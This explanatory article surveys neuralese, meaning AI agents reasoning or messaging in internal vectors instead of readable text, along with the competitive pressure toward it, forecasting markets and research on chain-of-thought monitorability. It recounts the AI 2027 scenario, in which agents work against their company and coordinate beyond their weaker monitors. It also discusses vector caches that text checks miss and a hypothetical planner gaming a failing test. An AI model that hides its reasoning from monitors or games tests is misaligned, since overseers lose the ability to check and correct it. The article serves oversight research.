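# Competitive Pressure Toward Neuralese and Proposed Norms for Legible Communication Between AI Agents

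## What are neuralese and legible agent communication?

Neuralese is reasoning or communication that an AI system keeps in its internal numbers instead of putting it into human language. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and sometimes working with other agents. In legible agent communication, which most systems still use, agents write to each other in text that a person, or a monitor trained on human language, can read and understand as the receiving agent does. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, describes the usual arrangement, in which a planner proposes a strategy, a critic answers, and a coder edits the plan, all in text that also serves as an audit log.

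Some forecasters expect competition to end this arrangement. Vectors, the lists of numbers inside a model, carry more information than words and may be more efficient to exchange, so a developer whose agents exchanged vectors instead of text might gain an advantage over competitors. Others propose that developers, protocol designers or regulators keep the messages readable, because overseers have few other ways to notice early that an AI system is misbehaving.

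### One message, sent two ways

Suppose a planning agent and a coding agent are repairing a calendar program that shows meetings at the wrong hour to users abroad. The planner has searched the code and must tell the coder which file to change and why. In text, the message might be "Change parser.py. It drops the time zone when it reads a date."

The planner produces that sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns every token so far into a vector and runs the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them based on the earlier text. The resulting vector at each token is the hidden state. According to *Reflections on Neuralese*, the model then converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Suppose that after "Change" the planner gives parser.py a 60 percent chance and calendar.py 30 percent. (A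 real file name takes several tokens, but the procedure is the same for each.) If the planner draws parser.py, it adds the name to the text and repeats the process for the next token. When the sentence is complete, the coder turns the tokens back into vectors and begins its own computation from them.

The coder receives only the planner's words, so it doesn't get the 30 percent for calendar.py unless the planner writes more to include it. Quanta Magazine (2025) compared this loss to the definition that is always lost when a photograph is digitized. But an onlooker gets a file name and a reason, and can open parser.py to check the claim and stop the coder before it edits anything.

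In latent communication, the planner sends its internal numbers instead of generating tokens. Liu sorts the methods partly by what the sender transmits. One option is a hidden state, which in the simplest version goes from the planner's last layer into the coder's first, as if it were a piece of input. Another is the planner's key-value cache, the numbers a model stores for every token and layer to avoid reprocessing old text. The coder then continues roughly as though it had read everything the planner read. Either way, the message can include the doubt about calendar.py, since a hidden state holds thousands of numbers while a token carries about 17 bits. The onlooker sees that a message passed, when, and how large it was, and then sees parser.py change. The reason for the change may well be in the numbers, but extracting it takes interpretability tools or a translator.

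The choice between words and vectors also arises inside the planner, which reasons in text before it writes to the coder. It might write, for example, that the fault appears only abroad, so it should suspect time zones and check where the program reads dates. This text is its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier systems, information moves up through the layers and can return from later layers to earlier ones only through written tokens. Reasoning that takes more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through text at some point. According to the paper, this text usually means what it appears to mean because the model learned to write by imitating people, but nothing in the design guarantees it.

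Recurrent depth loosens the constraint by running the same layers several times before the model writes a token. A model with this design is also called a looped transformer. A related design feeds the hidden state forward into the next step in place of a token; *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calls looping "vertical" recurrence and feeding forward "horizontal". Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a way to compare such designs with ordinary ones, by counting the longest run of consecutive computing steps that does not pass through readable text. For a looped model, that is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. Sixty layers run twice are about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model, but a developer can raise the number of loops much further. With enough loops, the planner could get from the symptom to the file without writing anything, and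 then send its one English sentence. Redwood lists added depth as one possible reason why OpenAI's Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

### Where the word comes from

The word "neuralese" first referred to messages between agents. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied small neural networks that learn to cooperate in games. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection. At every step, each car's network takes in its own view, its memory and a vector of 64 numbers from the other car, then outputs an action and a new vector. The networks developed this code themselves during training, because cars that coordinated earned more reward. The paper describes the result as "an artificial language we might call 'neuralese.'" An observer cannot tell from the raw numbers whether the cars are reporting their coordinates at every step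 or only announcing when they enter and leave the crossing.

They wanted to translate it, and had no bilingual speakers to learn from. Their solution was to treat two messages as equivalent if both lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Write β(z, x) for that belief: the probabilities a listener who sees x assigns to the speaker's possible situations after message z. The distance between a vector z and an English phrase z′ is then

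q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, x) ‖ β(z′, x) ) ],

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and E averages over the contexts in which the messages are likely to occur. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the smallest q. In a simplified version of the game, with rewards between 0 and 1, the researchers proved that a rational listener who works from a translation with q no greater than D loses at most √(2D) of the expected reward.

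The method did better on naming colours than on driving. For the driving game, the researchers built a simulated human listener that read a translated message and guessed which of two situations the speaker was in. The listener was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The score was 77 percent for human messages and 85 percent when one trained network listened to another. The networks were tiny, and the researchers could list every possible state of the game.

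Andreas and colleagues also warn that a translator tuned for task success can misinform a person using it to read agents' vectors. In their example, one language has a name for every shape, while another only distinguishes shapes with "few" sides from shapes with "many". A listener who speaks the second language must pull a lever according to the size of the shape. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever. For this reason, they chose to preserve beliefs in translation.

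By 2025, "neuralese" had come to describe reasoning within a single model. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published that April, uses the word for a model that passes its own vectors back to its early layers instead of writing its thoughts down. The scenario adds long-term memory stored as vectors. All of a company's agents share some of this memory, so it is also a channel between agents. For example, a planning agent can store something that a coding agent retrieves the next day.

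Other writers define neuralese more narrowly. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, following the taxonomy in *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it as "reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence" and sets the threshold at 10,000 heavy serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, without passing through text. One pass through Qwen3-235B, a deep open model, takes about 470. A single vector sent from planner to coder is not neuralese by that standard, since two such passes total fewer than a thousand operations. The agents would have to exchange vectors more than twenty times in a row. The wider sense is more useful for a dispute about messages, because an onlooker can no longer see the planner's reasoning once the first vector is sent.

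### Three places where vectors could replace text

One place neuralese can occur is in a model's own reasoning. If a planning agent reasons in vectors but writes to a coding agent in English, a reader can see what the planner recommends but not how it reached that recommendation.

Another is the traffic between copies of one developer's model. If planner and coder are the same model, their internal numbers mean the same things and need no conversion. Research has concentrated on this easy case. Twelve of the eighteen works in Liu's survey assume identical models, and only two connect models of different design. A developer could also make the change on its own servers without asking anyone. Redwood Research regards a swarm of agents that share opaque state as more worrying than one model that thinks opaquely, because each agent added to the channel increases the amount of computation that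 never appears as text. Its depth count does not capture a switch from text to vectors among models that are already deeply recurrent, so it also proposes measuring the total computation inside any set of models that interact without text. It adds that building deeply recurrent models may take a lot of research, but connecting them afterwards may be very easy.

The remaining place is the traffic between agents from different developers, whose models may use vectors of different lengths. A cache from a Llama model 4,096 numbers wide does not fit a Qwen model 5,120 wide, and vectors of the same width can still have different meanings. Each side would also have to open its model's internals to the exchange. Liu advises treating a pure vector channel between organisations as an untrusted binary interface, and considers text the better choice there. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that agents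 running in separate places now coordinate over common protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent-to-Agent messaging.

Most published evidence concerns a single model's own reasoning, and much less concerns messages between agents. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) faults earlier attempts to repair multi-agent failures for largely overlooking what agents tell each other, and *When Messages Go Wrong* finds that systematic studies of faulty messages remain limited. Results about chains of thought may not apply to messages. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a reasoning model's chain of thought as a private space in which training punishes nothing, but a message to another agent is an output, and developers do train outputs to look good. With several agents, the reasoning behind a decision is also scattered over many contexts and handoffs, and according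 to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), no single log holds all of it.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

An overseer may not be able to rely on a log even if it is in plain English. A message is legible if a reader can follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade the legibility of a model's reasoning from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still get a 4. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same result. The message "Change parser.py", with no reason given, would be fully legible but score badly on coverage.

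A message is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced it. Suppose the planner had chosen parser.py because an edit there would make a failing test pass without fixing the calendar, but had still written the line about time zones. That line would be readable and plausible but misleading. Faithfulness is hard to establish. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ask for proof that the model's internal numbers encode the stated step and that this encoding helps cause the output. Emmons and colleagues do not try to measure faithfulness because, they say, nobody can yet read a model's computation well enough.

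Monitorability, the property an overseer needs in practice, is how well one can tell from what a system writes or does whether it is misbehaving. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes tests of monitorability as checking whether a monitor with the model's outputs can predict some property of an agent's actions, such as whether an action is harmful. The result depends on the monitor as much as on the text.

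Li and colleagues describe a case in which legible text from a single model's reasoning misled the monitors. A model inspecting a piece of code claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory, so that copying the string would overflow the space. The argument reads well, but it is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. All three AI judges accepted it, even though they had the code and a reference answer, while two human reviews rejected it. As far as anyone knows, this was an error rather than a deception, but a coder acting on such a message would be just as misled.

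The properties can also diverge in the other direction. In the same paper's second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a model received a hint that appealed to authority, even though seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning text may not have helped the monitor. An incomplete account can still reveal misbehaviour, which is why Korbak and colleagues defend monitoring while conceding that chains of thought leave things out. For example, if the planner writes anywhere that the edit will get the test to pass, a monitor can catch it even if the rest of the account is incomplete.

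Messages between agents have a weakness that a lone chain of thought lacks, because a system can send vectors alongside the text. Liu cites evidence that checking only the visible text can miss tampering with the cache sent with it. The person then reads about parser.py while the coder acts on something else. A message is therefore legible only if the person understands it the same way the receiving agent does.

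Models can also produce text that is no longer readable language, a middle case between plain text and vectors. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, three openly available reasoning models, often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning and then give coherent answers, while Claude models' reasoning stays more readable. Emmons and colleagues, however, gave R1 a legibility score of 99 percent. They graded only reasoning that had led to correct answers, which may explain part of the difference between the two findings.

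The best-known example comes from OpenAI's o3, which wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, treats such passages as a sign that models' reasoning is becoming harder to read. *The unintelligibility is ours* gives two explanations. One is that garbled reasoning is like private notes, written in a shorthand that evolved with use and that only its writer can read. The other is that o3's writing drifted aimlessly because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. The repetition supports this second explanation, since an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat the same word. The difference matters to an overseer, who might be able to learn a shorthand but would learn little from text produced by aimless drift.

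This evidence is all about reasoning inside one model, but a planner and a coder trained together could develop a shared shorthand, in which "parser tz disclaim" might be enough to get the right edit made. *13 Arguments* excludes such drift from its definition of neuralese. In its count, Redwood Research treats the words as text, however garbled, as long as the model first learned them from human writing. In the AI 2027 story, an artificial language that people cannot follow would play much the same role as vectors, but a ban on vector messages would not cover it.

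## Why do forecasters expect competition to push AI systems away from text?

AI 2027 tells a detailed story of how competition could lead AI models to stop using text, both in their reasoning and in messages between their copies. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents do more and more of its research, and DeepCent, a Chinese competitor a few months behind. In March 2027, thousands of copies of OpenBrain's Agent-2 find a way to make reasoning in vectors worthwhile, and the company builds the method into its next model, Agent-3.

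The forecasting group, which includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, knew of no leading company using neuralese in a frontier model as of April 2025. They guessed that the gain was too small to justify slower training. An ordinary model can train on every word of "This is an example" at once, because the text supplies the input for each prediction in advance. If each step also needs a vector from the step before, the model must process the sentence one token at a time, which leaves the chips partly idle. The group expected the tradeoff to become much more favourable by April 2027, because techniques would improve and a larger share of training would come after the first pass over existing text.

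By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-3 is supposed to monitor them, but it understands Agent-4's neuralese no better than people understand Agent-3's. Then signs appear that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it while DeepCent is two months behind.

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and soon 400,000 copies of a successor, Agent-5, share a global memory bank and work as "a near-perfect hive mind". In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 against, and OpenBrain locks the shared memory. Half a million copies of Agent-4 then have to write to each other in English on Slack. Safety researchers use weaker models, which can read all the messages, to look for lies. Because the copies can no longer coordinate, they give contradictory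 answers to the same questions. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which thinks in English.

Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead even though the President makes five trailing American companies sell it most of their computing power. The return to English is brief. Safer-3 goes back to a design like Agent-4's, which people cannot read but the trusted Safer-2 can. Opaque systems therefore prevail in both endings, but in this one a legible model came first and could supervise them.

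The 20 and the 70 are guesses made for the story's plot. They also combine two changes, since Agent-4 both reasoned in vectors and shared vector memory, so the story contains no estimate of what would be lost by requiring only that messages be readable. The group also allows that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

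The dates in *AI 2027* have slipped since it was published. A note from July 2025 moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, found quantitative progress running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It graded only predictions for 2025, so it did not cover neuralese. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the switch to neuralese would come about three years after publication instead of two, moving it from April 2027 to spring 2028. However, the pace of benchmarks and revenue is a poor guide to when one architectural idea will become useful. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its general forecasts slightly earlier.

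### How much more can a vector carry?

The technical case for neuralese usually begins with bandwidth. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 such answers, so a token carries at most 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

or nearly 4,000 times as much. On this count a single vector has room for about 3,000 words of English. AI 2027 makes the same comparison and puts the advantage, more cautiously, at over 1,000 times.

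Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 16.6 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, which almost never happens in real text. In the calendar example, the planning agent gave parser.py a 60 percent chance and calendar.py 30 percent. If the remaining 10 percent goes to one other file, the name the agent writes carries about 1.3 bits on average. The vector would reach its limit only if the receiving agent could distinguish every possible setting of all 4,096 numbers and respond differently to each. In practice, many nearby settings have the same effect, and part of any hidden state concerns grammar or the next word, which doesn't help the receiving agent.

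A tighter limit is that the planner computes the vector from text it has read or written. If the coding agent is a copy of the same model and has the same text, it can compute the vector itself. The message then saves the coder some work but contains nothing new. It carries new information only to the extent that the planner has seen things the coder has not.

The coder may not need much information, either. Picking one file out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and the planner could express its doubt in a dozen or so extra tokens. Vectors should help most when the planner has drawn on a lot of material the coder has not read, and its understanding would take pages to describe.

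*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists bandwidth first among six arguments for a transition, but it also gives further reasons to doubt that argument. Tokens may divide the space of vectors along the lines that matter, in which case the lost detail is superfluous. The bottleneck may even help, because early layers can specialise in reading text when they don't also have to handle everything left over from the previous step. The post answers with a point from the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for machines that compute with rich vectors consisted of tokens for "mouth noises". That is a fair reason to expect something better than English to exist, but it doesn't show how much better it would be or how much a developer would have to spend to find it.

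*Why Do AI Agents Communicate in Human Language?* (Zhou et al., 2025) applies the argument to messages between agents. The paper argues that human language suits agents poorly because its structure does not match the vector spaces in which models compute, so agents lose information and drift apart as they convert between the two. This assumes that the lost information would have changed what the receiver did, and that sender and receiver give their vectors the same meaning, which can be expected only of copies of one model. Experiments are needed to show how much agents gain in practice.

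### Is the technology moving that way?

The remaining arguments in *13 Arguments* are about reasoning inside one model, and the best supported concerns the economics of training. Recurrence slows pre-training, when a model learns to predict existing text, far more than it slows post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Recurrence slows this less because the model already has to produce its answer one token at a time.

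Until recently, according to the post, companies used about 100 times more computing power for pre-training than for post-training, but xAI's announcement of its Grok 4 model seemed to imply equal amounts. If recurrence doubled the computing power needed for pre-training and left post-training unchanged, the total would rise by 99 percent at the old ratio but only 50 percent at the new one. A developer might reduce the increase further by pre-training an ordinary model and making it recurrent afterwards. The argument depends on post-training continuing to grow and on conversion working for large models.

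Researchers have been trying to make recurrence work, and the post counts at least ten papers in a year on recurrent language models. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary transformer into a recurrent one, which keeps pre-training parallel. Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model by tracing errors back through only its last few loops, which takes less compute and makes training more stable. Neither model scored impressively on benchmarks, and nobody had scaled up either method when the post appeared in late 2025, so this research was weak evidence at the time. It is stronger evidence now that Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, has described OpenAI's use of recurrent depth in part of Astra.

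Two of the arguments are more abstract. One is that it should be easier to build good reasoning directly into a model's weights through training than to train the model to write out useful steps, because steps can be combined in many more ways inside the network than in a string of tokens. That holds only if the network is deep enough to carry out all the steps before it has to write something. The other argument is that neuralese is strictly more powerful in the limit, because a model that can think in hidden vectors and also write a chain of thought can do everything a text-only model does, and can use the hidden vectors whenever they are more efficient. The logic is hard to fault, but it leaves out the training time and engineering needed to add this ability. A developer could do better by spending the same money on a larger text-based model.

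The argument from human thinking is the weakest of the six. Albert Einstein reported that words seemed to play no role in his thought, some people have no inner monologue, and a 2015 study found no correlation between impaired inner speech and problems with attention or executive function. That study had 11 patients and tested inner speech only by silent rhyming, and the post includes a caution against relying on the analogy. The analogy has very little bearing on messages between agents, because people who think without words still have to communicate in words, while copies of a model have another channel.

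After setting these six arguments against seven on the other side, the post's author was "not much closer to having a confident opinion".

### From one developer's gain to everyone's

Even if vectors are better, the claim that every developer will use them needs a separate argument. If one developer switches and its agents do the same work faster or more cheaply, a competitor that stays with text loses customers if it sells its agents, and falls behind in research if it uses them internally. The competitor can switch too, accept the loss, or try to get every developer to agree to use text.

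Without an agreement, switching away from text looks best to each developer, whatever the other does. Switching wins a lead if the other stays with text and prevents a loss if the other has already switched. Both may therefore end up with systems they can't read and roughly the same relative position as before, even though each would have preferred that both stay with text. Part of the harm from weaker oversight also falls on people outside the two companies, so neither has to take all of it into account.

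This argument assumes that the gain is large enough to outweigh what the developer loses, such as the ability to debug its agents by reading what they wrote, and that competitors find out about the gain or at least fear it. If both conditions hold, few writers expect restraint. *13 Arguments* considers it unlikely that companies would keep using visible reasoning for long if neuralese models turned out to be much more capable. A commenter there noted that even Anthropic builds frontier models and predicted that all AI companies would adopt such a breakthrough once they had reduced its immediate behavioural problems to the usual level, and the author agreed.

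Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, sees more room for choice. Companies won't necessarily deploy the best-performing design, and they might avoid one that is harder to make safe, either voluntarily or under government pressure.

A close race makes it harder for the leading company to keep its AI agents legible if doing so slows research. AI 2027 imagined the leader 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors, but when the group graded its predictions, it put the lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. If, using the scenario's research speeds, the leader dropped from 70 times normal speed to 20 to keep its agents legible while its closest competitor worked at 70, a two-month lead would disappear in under three months and a nine-month lead in about a year. If legibility slowed research by only a tenth, even the two-month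 lead would last 20 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much research speed companies gain by abandoning text, which the scenario only assumes.

The pressure should be greatest among copies of one model inside one company. The copies already represent information with the same vectors, and the developer needs nobody's consent to connect them. Customers who like to read an agent's reasoning never see this traffic, so the developer gives up less by making it opaque. People also couldn't read most of it, because the volume is far too large. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027 and relies on weaker AI systems to monitor them. When the copies are doing AI research, a small advantage can compound because any gain helps build the next model.

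Training may add to this. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on research problems that it must solve together with a thousand other copies, and the score depends on the joint result. This training rewards whatever channel coordinates the copies best. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post that shares an author with *13 Arguments*, mentions a long-standing speculation that swarms of agents communicate more easily in neuralese than in legible English. It raises the possibility that the recent sharp growth in multi-agent training explains why a looped model has appeared now, but says it is hard to see why looping in particular would help a swarm. Looping deepens each agent's private computation and opens no new channel between agents. The growing share of reinforcement learning seems a more likely cause.

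The same post compares the number of loops to a dial, which a developer might be able to turn up with little effort as soon as competition makes it necessary. A company's internal channels are also adjustable, and the company can scale them back. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain closes its shared memory with one decision, but no single company could withdraw a vector format that a whole industry had adopted. So a single developer could most easily reverse course where competitive pressure is strongest, if it were willing to accept what it would lose.

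### What odds do forecasters give?

Schulz asked because neuralese would undermine the safety argument proposed in the roadmap. That argument would show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning it did write. The roadmap therefore links to prediction markets on whether neuralese will arrive, hosted on Manifold, where people bet play money. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* covers models that the AI community widely ranks among the best three to five ("SOTA" means state of the art) and that are either public or doing real work inside a company. A companion market, *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*, uses the same definitions but covers all such models. The table gives the probabilities in late 2025; the October figures are from the month the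 roadmap came out.

| By | At least one model, 31 October 2025 | At least one model, 14 December 2025 | All models, 15 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 1 July 2027 | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 January 2028 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| 1 January 2029 | 66% | 66% | 62% |
| 1 January 2030 | 83% | 87% | 69% |

Together, the two markets roughly forecast whether the other leading models would follow once one used neuralese. Dividing the December price for all leading models using it by 2030 by the price for at least one doing so gives a 79 percent chance that all will, provided at least one does. The same calculation for July 2027 gives 100 percent, as if the others would follow at once. But only about seven people had traded in one market and two in the other, so these figures deserve about as much weight as the guesses of a few interested people. The prices for January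 2028 are also inconsistent, because they imply a higher chance that all leading models use neuralese than that at least one does, which is impossible.

Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) drew more forecasters. In August 2025, the median forecast from 13 people was 19 June 2027. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to September 2028, with a 10 percent chance of a date after 1 January 2030. By mid-November, 49 people had taken part and the estimate had moved to 1 December 2027.

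Two more Manifold markets show how much a forecast depends on the definition of neuralese. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, which runs to the end of 2030, stood at 86 percent in early November 2025 and 70 percent on 1 February 2026. Its creator would probably resolve it as "yes" for any model whose thinking people cannot follow, including one that doesn't reason in vectors but whose written reasoning starts out as English and becomes unintelligible in later training.

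Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, a market by the researcher Fabien Roger, is much stricter. It concerns the first publicly announced AI system that speeds up AI progress 30-fold. To count as using text, the system must never go through more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through something like words, and must use at least a million operations to produce an answer. The market gave this a 47 percent chance in December 2025. The other 53 percent includes both neuralese and systems that would fail because they answered in fewer than a million operations. *13 Arguments* was slightly more optimistic about text than this market.

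All of these questions are about how a model reasons, not whether agents will send each other vectors, so a developer could connect its agents' caches without affecting how most of them resolve. The odds also all predate the news about Astra, which might or might not count. Schulz's markets include any design that lets a hidden state pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times before it becomes a token, so a looped model could qualify if its number of loops is adjustable, but not if it is fixed. Under Roger's rule, a model as deep as GPT-3 could run about 250 loops per token and still count as using text, based on the figures in the September 2026 post.

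## Why might agents keep using text without any rule?

Agents could keep writing to each other in English even if no developer cared about oversight, as long as switching to vectors had more drawbacks than benefits. Models learn to reason from human text, and text is the only medium that models from every company already share, so a developer that abandons it starts at a considerable disadvantage.

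*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists seven reasons to doubt that transition. Recurrent models are less efficient to train, natural language may be a local optimum, and past attempts at recurrence have not worked at scale. Deep models also take longer over each example, and people rely heavily on words even if some can think without them. The other two reasons are that readable reasoning is valuable for business and for safety. All seven are about reasoning inside one model. The main reason to expect text between companies is that their models have no other language in common, which the list leaves out.

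### Training in sequence

In an ordinary transformer, a token's vector at each layer depends only on the vectors one layer below, for that token and the tokens before it. Once the text exists, a chip can compute the first layer for every token at once, then the second layer, and so on. This works whether a person wrote the text or the model sampled it earlier. A model with 100 layers therefore needs about 100 consecutive steps to process a passage of 8,000 tokens.

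Now suppose the model also receives its own last hidden state with each new token. In the notation of Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, the input at position t becomes

u_t = e_t ⊗ h_{t−1},

where e_t is the vector for the token itself, h_{t−1} is the top-layer hidden state at the previous token, and ⊗ is a learned way of merging the two. The model can't begin on a token until the previous one has passed through every layer, so the same passage takes 100 × 8,000 = 800,000 consecutive steps. The total arithmetic hardly changes, but the chip can do far less of it at once.

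Some of this slowdown also affects reinforcement learning, which is nearly exempt according to the case for a transition. Every model generates answers one token at a time, but an ordinary model can then score all the tokens of a finished answer in one parallel pass. Wang and colleagues point out that a model with hidden-state feedback must instead replay the answer token by token whenever a different version of the model generated it.

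The best reply is that a developer can approximate the sequential computation with a few parallel passes. Wang and colleagues first run the model normally over the whole text. They then shift every hidden state one place to the right, merge it with the token there, and run the model again over all positions in parallel. Each extra pass carries information one token further. In one schedule, 75 percent of training used one pass, 22 percent used two and 3 percent used three, for an average of 1.28. Without the three-pass portion, the model became unstable once the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. The resulting billion-parameter models matched or approached ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text.

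The newest result is less favorable to feedback. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer read the deeper layers' output from the previous token, and use two passes in the last quarter of training. For a model of fixed size, this takes 25 percent more computing power and helps as much as 38 percent more training text. But a developer who uses the extra computing power to train a larger ordinary model does about as well. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters and uses only 162 million of them for each token, so the comparison could come out differently at frontier scale. Feedback could also be the better choice for a developer that is running out of fresh text. For now, the extra computing power needed to train in sequence has fallen from a prohibitive amount to about a quarter, and the gain roughly makes up for it.

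Both designs still write text that would look ordinary to a reader, while a chain of hidden states runs alongside it. If a model as deep as Qwen3-235B worked this way, the chain would pass the post's threshold for neuralese, 10,000 serial operations, within 22 tokens.

The problem with looping a model's layers is that it slows training, and according to the post, companies rarely let a training run exceed six months. If doubling the model's depth doubles the time each batch of examples takes, the run gets through half as many batches. Larger batches make up for this only to a point. But a deeper model may learn more from each example, and the post leaves open which effect is larger.

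The argument from past failures has weakened the most since the post was written. Researchers have known for 30 years that recurrence tends to make training unstable, so according to the post, any easy remedy would have been found by now. Work on models that reason in continuous vectors is still small in scale, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) counts 8 billion parameters as large. But Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, which *Attention Latent Feedback* cites, runs its middle layers three times per token, and OpenAI reportedly uses recurrent depth in part of Astra. The claim "none that work at scale" may still be true of feeding hidden states from token to token, but it is no longer true of looping layers.

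These costs help keep the planning agent's own reasoning in text, but not its communication with other agents. Without any recurrent training, the planner can pass its key-value cache to a coding agent that runs the same model.

### The pull of human language

Agents might keep using text because natural language is a local optimum for reasoning, an argument the post credits to James Chua. Training changes a model in small steps, each chosen to improve its score, and at a local optimum every small step makes the score worse, even if something better lies further away. Web pages and machine-written training data contain reasoning written out in words, so pre-training favours models that reason the same way. There is no comparable collection of vectors from which a planner could learn to think through a time-zone bug.

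If a developer replaced the planner's written thoughts with vectors, the model would initially do worse because it had never received such inputs. Reinforcement learning could improve it, but slowly at first, because a model that rarely succeeds produces little to reinforce. Even if vectors were cheaper to use, retraining might cost more than they saved. The model would also still have to write emails and code, which would require translation at the end if its concepts were far from human ones. The closer its concepts were to human ones, the less it would gain from thinking in vectors.

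Some evidence suggests that this pull is real. With feedback switched on, one of Wang and colleagues' models often wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems, as if its hidden states were carrying out some of the reasoning. The effect weakened after fine-tuning on instructions, or when the prompt included worked examples. The researchers suspect that examples written by ordinary models led theirs to write out its reasoning in full again. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) avoids sequential training, but only by giving the model a target for each hidden thought, and people or other models must first write those targets in natural language.

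DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that drafts a block of text and refines it over several rounds, passes vectors from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that the model did as well on benchmarks when those vectors were cut down to the eight most likely tokens at each position. The vectors could hold much more information, but the model apparently used them mostly for guesses about words. However, its design pushes the vectors towards tokens, and the paper warns that a different design or heavy reinforcement learning might make them much more opaque.

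A developer can move away from language gradually, which weakens the local-optimum argument. Wang and colleagues start from an ordinary, partly trained model and keep its tokens, adding vector feedback only in the last quarter of training. After fine-tuning, one of their models solved 67.9 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems with feedback off and 71.0 percent with it on. If each small addition of vectors helps a little, performance doesn't have to drop before it improves, and the text could gradually become less important while still looking the same.

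The post's analogy with human thought suggests that words may be more reliable than continuous thoughts because they come in separate units. A slight error in a vector can grow as it passes from agent to agent, whereas an agent that reads "parser.py" starts again from exactly that name. Consistent with this, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that written reasoning did better at exact, step-by-step work such as arithmetic, while latent reasoning did better at exploring many possibilities. The post also suggests, however, that people may think in words only because they need words to talk to each other. That is a fair objection about private thought, but agents use messages to talk to each other.

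### Reasoning that gets easier to monitor by accident

Even if agents keep using text, it could become useless to an overseer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reward depended only on a correct answer in the correct format. Each 800-step run used mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or a mixture of these.

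For most of their tests, the researchers planted hints in questions and had another model, the monitor, judge from the written reasoning whether a hint swayed the answer. The score is the share of swayed answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unswayed answers it clears. A monitor that catches 70 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.56, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

In the first 300 steps, the score rose by between 0.06, for training on science, and 0.17, for instruction-following. These figures are averages over both models and use the best point in the period, so they slightly overstate the gains. Over the next 500 steps, the score changed by between −0.04, for mathematics, and 0.09, for the full mixture. Monitorability did not simply follow ability. For example, Qwen3-4B became clearly harder to monitor on code after training on science.

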